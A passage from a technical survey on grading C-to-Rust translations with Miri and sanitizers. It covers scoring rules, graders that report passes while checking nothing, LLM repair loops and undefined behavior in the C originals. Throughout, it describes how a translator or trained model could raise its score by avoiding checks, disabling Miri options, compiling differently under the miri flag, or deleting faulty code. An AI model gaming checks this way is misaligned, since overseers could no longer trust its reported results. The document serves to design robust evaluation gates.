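Translation C still calls C functions that the others have replaced. The next table compares three ways to score the translations. The first two use the share of tests that pass. The third gives 0 if any test fails or has undefined behavior, 1 if all 16 tests are clean, and 0.3 if the result is incomplete.

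| Translation | Unchecked counts as a pass | Unchecked counts as a failure | Unchecked is separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

The first rule gives C a perfect score, although Miri has barely checked it. The second gives the same score to A, which has no known error, and B, which has UB, and it puts C far below both. The third puts the two translations with known errors last. If A's slow test finishes cleanly with a longer time limit, A's score rises to 1.

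The score for an incomplete result, *v*, determines whether avoiding the check raises a translation's expected score. If a translation has a chance *q* of UB that the tests would reveal, its expected score is 1 − *q* when Miri can run everything and *v* when it can't. Avoiding the check therefore raises the expected score if *q* is greater than 1 − *v*. With *v* = 1, this is true at any risk of UB, and with *v* = 0.3, only if the risk is above 70%. Setting *v* to 0 removes the incentive, but then an incomplete result scores the same as proven UB. If the socket tests are removed in advance, the grader can choose a low *v* without penalizing translations for incomplete results they can't avoid.

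Partial credit, with 0 for any UB and otherwise the share of clean tests, could reward a translator for avoiding checks. Under this rule, A would get 15/16 and C would get 3/16. Making one test unsupported would lower the score by only 1/16, while UB in that test would reduce it to 0. A translator would therefore score higher on average by avoiding the check whenever the risk of UB in that test was above about 6%.

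### Passes that check nothing

A gate can also report a clean run when the tools checked little or nothing. This may be accidental, or training may have favored translations that happen to switch off a check. In most cases, the remedy is for the grader, not the translator, to control the tests, options and build files.

A test run passes even if it runs no tests. Rust programs can mark individual tests for Miri to skip, a name filter can match no tests, and `cargo-nextest` doesn't run documentation examples. The acceptance test should compare the names of the tests that finished with its list of required tests, and count any missing ones as unchecked.

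Code can use the `miri` flag to compile differently under Miri. This is a legitimate way to replace C functions, but the replacements belong in the grader's files. To find other uses of the flag, the grader can have the compiler print the source after macro expansion and conditional compilation, once with the flag and once without. If the translated code differs between the two, the acceptance test has not tested the program that users will run.

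Miri has options that turn off its checks for alignment, data races, aliasing or invalid values, and turning off the invalid-value checks also turns off the aliasing checks. Developers use these options to concentrate on one kind of error at a time, but Jung and colleagues warn in Miri's documentation that they can make Miri miss UB. A project's configuration files can also set options, so the acceptance test should use its own copies of these files and record the final options for each run.

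A sanitizer can report an error without any test being marked as failed. When AddressSanitizer finds an error, it stops the process that the tests share, so the remaining tests never run and no test gets a "failed" line. ThreadSanitizer usually lets the program continue after reporting a data race, so every test can still print "ok". A script that only counts "ok" and "failed" lines would miss the race. The acceptance check should run each test in its own process and save both the exit code and the sanitizer's report.

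The exit code alone isn't enough either. Hassnain describes a poker program, translated by a system called SACTOR, in which one function returned true for every card. The program's test printed that it had failed but exited with code 0, and SACTOR checked only the exit code. In another case, a translation of the Unix tool `head` lost 4,095 bytes of a test file. The loss went undetected because the test sent the output to a device that rejects all data.

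A check can also run without comparing the translation with the original. VERT, one of the eleven translators, used the model checker Kani to make this comparison, but because of a mistake in how the test chose its inputs, none of the 90 recorded passes reached it. VERT's fuzzing command, as released, only replayed saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmark programs came with any.

Reading the script may not reveal this kind of mistake, so the grader should test the gate on translations with known errors. The grader could start with the ten defects in the buffer module, adding each one to a good translation, together with a test that triggers it, and confirming that the gate gives the expected verdict. Only one of the 34 translators in Hassnain's survey had tested its check this way. Hassnain's own test programs caught between 20% and 91% of planted bugs, depending on the translator. The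 lowest figure was for a set of Unix tools, where many of the missed bugs were in code that no input reached.

The test inputs matter as much as the script. *Yuga* (2023), which presents a static analyzer for wrong lifetime annotations in Rust, also tried Miri on 27 planted bugs. Miri detected all 27 when it ran a function written to exploit the bug, and none without such a function. *SafeTrans* (2025) reports that Miri and two static analyzers found nothing in its translations from C, but the researchers found null pointer errors carried over into unsafe Rust code. Miri may have missed them because the tests never produced a null pointer.

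### Miri's reports as feedback for language models

Most published work that uses Miri with language models feeds Miri's reports back to the model as repair instructions. The reports suit this purpose well because they identify the broken rule and the line of code.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AkiraRust*, describe a system that repairs Rust programs in a loop:

1. Miri runs the program and reports UB.
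2. A controller chooses one of several language-model agents. One adds an assertion, one changes the faulty code, one replaces unsafe code with safe code, and one looks up similar cases.
3. The system scores the new version, partly by its remaining errors. If the score gets much worse, it goes back to an earlier version.
4. Once the score is stable, another agent writes unit tests for the program's intended behavior and runs them.

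The researchers tested AkiraRust on programs from Miri's test suite, which cover 47 types of UB. All of its repairs passed in Miri, but only about 92% also passed the agent's tests of intended behavior. GPT-5 alone produced repairs that passed in Miri 75% of the time, and the three language models in the study typically kept the intended behavior in only 25% to 50% of cases. With GPT-5, AkiraRust took an average of 101 seconds per repair, compared with 442 seconds for human experts.

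RustBrain, an earlier system from the same group, shows a larger gap. *Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.3% of RustBrain's repairs passed in Miri, but its execution rate was only 80.4%. The AkiraRust paper defines this rate as the share of programs that pass that paper's check of intended behavior.

Even the 92% is uncertain, because a language model wrote the tests that produced it. When the researchers validated this agent on a sample of programs, it judged 17% of them correct, but more than half of those were wrong. Most programs in that sample were wrong to begin with, so the error rate for finished repairs is probably lower. The programs are also small, public and written to contain one error each, so results on them are weak evidence about repairing a large translation. Newer models may also do much better on them without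 any extra system.

The gap between the two rates matters more than the exact numbers because deleting the faulty code or returning early also removes UB. A function that panics on its first line passes Miri's UB checks and fails only the comparison of its output. A gate or reward therefore has to require both the right output and no UB report, with the expected output taken from the C program rather than from a model's prediction of what the code should do.

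Reinforcement learning is already used for C-to-Rust translation, for example in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) and *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). No one seems to have published measurements yet of the effect of including Miri or sanitizer reports in the reward. The closest evidence comes from repair, where the model can read the report and respond to it, whereas a reward in training reduces the report to a number.

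The report count would be a poor choice for that number. Miri stops at the first error in each test, so the count is the number of tests that hit an error, not the number of errors in the program. A model can fix a real bug without lowering the count if every affected test then stops at another bug. One bug in a function that every test calls would also raise the count more than five bugs in functions that only one test reaches.

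### Undefined behavior that the C program already had

An output comparison assumes that the C program's output is right, but on an input where the C program has UB, there is no right output. Here is an invented example:

```c
static const char grades[4] = {'A', 'B', 'C', 'D'};
static const char extras[4] = {'E', 'F', 'G', 'H'};

char grade(size_t i) { return grades[i]; }
```

The call `grade(4)` reads past the end of the array. Suppose the compiler places `extras` directly after `grades`, so the C program always returns `E`. A test that compares outputs then demands `E`, while a gate for UB demands that the translation not read past the array:

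| Translation | Output test | UB gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reads past the array through a raw pointer | passes if the memory layout is the same | rejects |
| indexes a Rust array and panics | fails | no UB |
| returns `A` for any invalid index | fails | no UB |
| joins the two arrays into one | passes | no UB |

Only the last version satisfies both. To write it, someone has to find out what the compiled C program happens to do, and this version turns an accident of memory layout into intended behavior.

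This conflict arises mainly from memory errors, for which Rust has no defined operation that does the same thing. Overflow in signed addition is also UB in C, but if the compiled C program wraps around, Rust's `wrapping_add` gives the same result without UB.

TRACTOR uses the compiled C program as its reference, a rule Okhravi and colleagues state as "C means what LLVM does." If the C program, compiled with clang on the test system, always gives the same output for an input, the translation should give that output too, even if it results from UB. But because automated scoring skips tests marked as having UB, a translator doesn't lose points if its translation stops at a known buffer overflow.

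The evaluators distinguish three ways a translation can handle the marked cases. It can preserve the UB, which at least keeps the behavior the same. It can stop with an error, either through explicit checks or because safe Rust panics. Or it can silently change what the program does, which they consider the worst option. They don't choose between the other two and write that the best way to handle UB is unclear.

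Hassnain used an automatic rule to find the remaining UB, which nobody has marked. A difference between the C and Rust programs counted only if the C program ran on that input under both GCC and clang without a report from AddressSanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. The C program's result also had to be the same at three optimization levels and with `char` both signed and unsigned. If any of these runs failed or timed out, the input didn't count.

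Without this step, most of the reported errors can be false. When Hassnain fuzzed 36 defective VERT translations for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported failures in 24, but only 6 were real differences on inputs where the C program had no UB. The false positives that Kim and colleagues found in their formal proofs had the same cause.

The rule can exclude too little or too much. The sanitizers didn't detect that one C program in the DARPA corpus read old data from the stack, so Hassnain excluded the program by hand. In contrast, the C version of the Unix tool `uniq` adds zero to a null pointer on every input, which is UB in the 2017 C standard but normally harmless. A translation of `uniq` crashed with a segmentation fault, but Hassnain couldn't count the crash because no input was free of UB. A gate that follows the rule strictly would therefore accept this translation.

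The best approach for most gates is to sort the inputs by whether the C program shows UB on them before testing any translation. Where the C program shows no sign of UB, the translation has to match its output and run without a report. Where the C program does have UB, the gate should still run the translation in Miri but shouldn't compare the outputs automatically. The translation may then stop with an error, but a report of UB is still a reason to reject it. If it continues and gives a different output from the C program, the gate should pass the case to a person, because users may depend on the old program's behavior. Harmless cases, such as the null pointer in `uniq`, can go on a short list of exceptions where a crash still counts as a failure.
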